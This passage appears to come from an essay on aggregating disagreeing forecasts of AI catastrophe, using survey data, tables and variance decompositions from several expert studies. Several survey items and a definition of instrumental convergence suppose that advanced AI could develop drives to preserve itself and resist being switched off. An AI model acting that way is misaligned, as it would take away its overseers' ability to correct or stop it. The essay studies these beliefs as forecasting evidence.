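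Another sign of shared error comes from the adversarial collaboration. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly take such a change to mean that surprising new information had come out, though they might also just follow their friends. Either way, members of a camp would tend to move together, which makes their errors more correlated and favours giving the camps nearly equal weight.

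Selection is harder to measure. The institute noticed that the sceptics in the collaboration spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Neither group took a personality test. Greater openness could also explain why experts who agree to join a long forecasting study might be more worried than their colleagues.

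It is best to correct such a bias within the camp, as LEAP does for ties to effective altruism. Lowering the whole camp's weight would also reduce the influence of members who don't have the bias.

### Different pictures of the world

Rosenberg's team found the clearest differences in people's basic assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of humanity was unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, often led less intelligent ones, such as large mammals, to die out. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously first.

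The two sides agreed that very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

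The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, so weighting the groups differently barely changes the combined estimate. Because this question changed both the period and the outcomes, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement about 2100 is only about timing.

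If differing worldviews are the main cause of the disagreement, a camp's size should affect its weight only if many of its members reached their view independently. Otherwise, a reader who thinks the concerned group's worldview has a 30% chance of being right should give the group's estimate 30% of the weight, whether it has 11 members or 11,000. Equal weights would be right only for a reader who finds the two worldviews equally plausible.

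It would also mean that the camps should not be defined by job title. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect future systems to have drives towards self-preservation, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

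The answers follow job titles only in part. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Human-level AI or better is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
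| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, so treating them as two camps would count one outlook twice. Safety researchers differed from both groups on most statements. But academics made up about two-thirds of respondents, and they probably included people on both sides, since their averages were near the middle of the scale and answers varied widely across the sample.

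How an analyst groups these respondents can reverse the overall result. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, counting every respondent equally gives an average of about 3.15, or slight agreement. Weighting the three jobs equally gives 2.80, or slight disagreement. Merging academics and industry staff into one camp, because they think alike, and giving that camp the same weight as the safety researchers lowers the average to 2.45.

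The evidence for two separate worldviews is weaker than the labels suggest. Field drew his clusters from correlations between answers, including correlations as weak as 0.25, where one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Correlated answers could equally come from people spread along a single scale from less to more worried, with no gap in the middle. Many respondents also held beliefs from both clusters. If 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

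The sample is also small. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and at most about ten of those were safety researchers. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training.

Field suspects that scepticism often comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Respondents who were less familiar with it were less worried, but the link was modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek the same means, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Worry may also lead people to read the research. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and then asked the questions again. None of the readings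 changed opinions much. One short reading is a weak test, but the result fits what happened in the tournament and the collaboration.

An analyst who wants to sort forecasters into camps by worldview would do best to ask about their premises, such as whether people can always switch an AI off. Asking whether catastrophic risks are overstated is too close to asking for the forecast itself, so it would bring back the problems of grouping people by opinion.

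### Tracing a disagreement to its source

For a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Karger and colleagues designed a survey to show where disagreement about AI's effect on the US economy comes from. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked each respondent how likely each was. They also asked for forecasts of GDP growth and other measures, both overall and assuming each level of progress.

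With those answers, one can split the total variance of an outcome Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario])

The first part is the variation that remains once the level of AI progress is known. The second comes from the differences between slow, moderate and rapid progress. (For the calculation, Karger's team combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario.) Each part then splits again, into a forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the shares are:

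| Source of variance | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI, given the level of progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Level of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The main result, in the right-hand column, is that about 98% of the economists' disagreement is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 2% is about how fast AI will progress. For labour force participation in 2050, the first accounts for 39.7% of the total variance and the second for 0.2%. Karger and colleagues contrast this with Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about the AI itself.

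Karger's team acknowledges that two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine systems of different ability, and the calculation would then count their disagreement as one about economics. The team thinks this effect is small because respondents' written explanations showed a fairly consistent understanding of the scenarios.

Nobody has published the same calculation for extinction, but a rough version is possible for the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration if we assume that an AI catastrophe requires the very capable AI that both sides expect by 2100. Dividing each side's final estimate by its probability for such AI gives a risk of 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 0.88). The two estimates differ by a factor of about 167 before the division and about 170 after it. On these figures, none of the gap comes from doubts about whether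 very capable AI will arrive.

The 2022 tournament also suggests that different timelines explain little of the disagreement. In its follow-up survey, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 closed only about a sixth of the gap between the camps' log odds of extinction. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* does report that AI experts expected certain capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. By 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters largely agreed about AI's impact by 2040.

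Beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risk people see. LEAP's median risk estimate is 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. But people would have to disagree a great deal about pace for this to explain an eightfold gap. The middle half of economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If we treat all other progress as slow, going from the bottom of that range to the top raises the risk only from 2.5% to 3.6%.

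Both rough calculations have the same weakness as the economic one. The sceptics' date of 2450 suggests that the AI they picture outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work is much less powerful than the AI the concerned group pictures. Some of the disagreement about consequences may therefore be about how far AI will advance beyond the level in the question.

The source of the disagreement matters for the weights because AI experts' best claim to extra weight is their better record of forecasting AI benchmarks. That record concerns how quickly AI improves, and disagreement about speed seems to explain little of the gap on extinction. Most of the gap comes from different expectations about what very capable AI will do, and neither camp has a track record of forecasting that.
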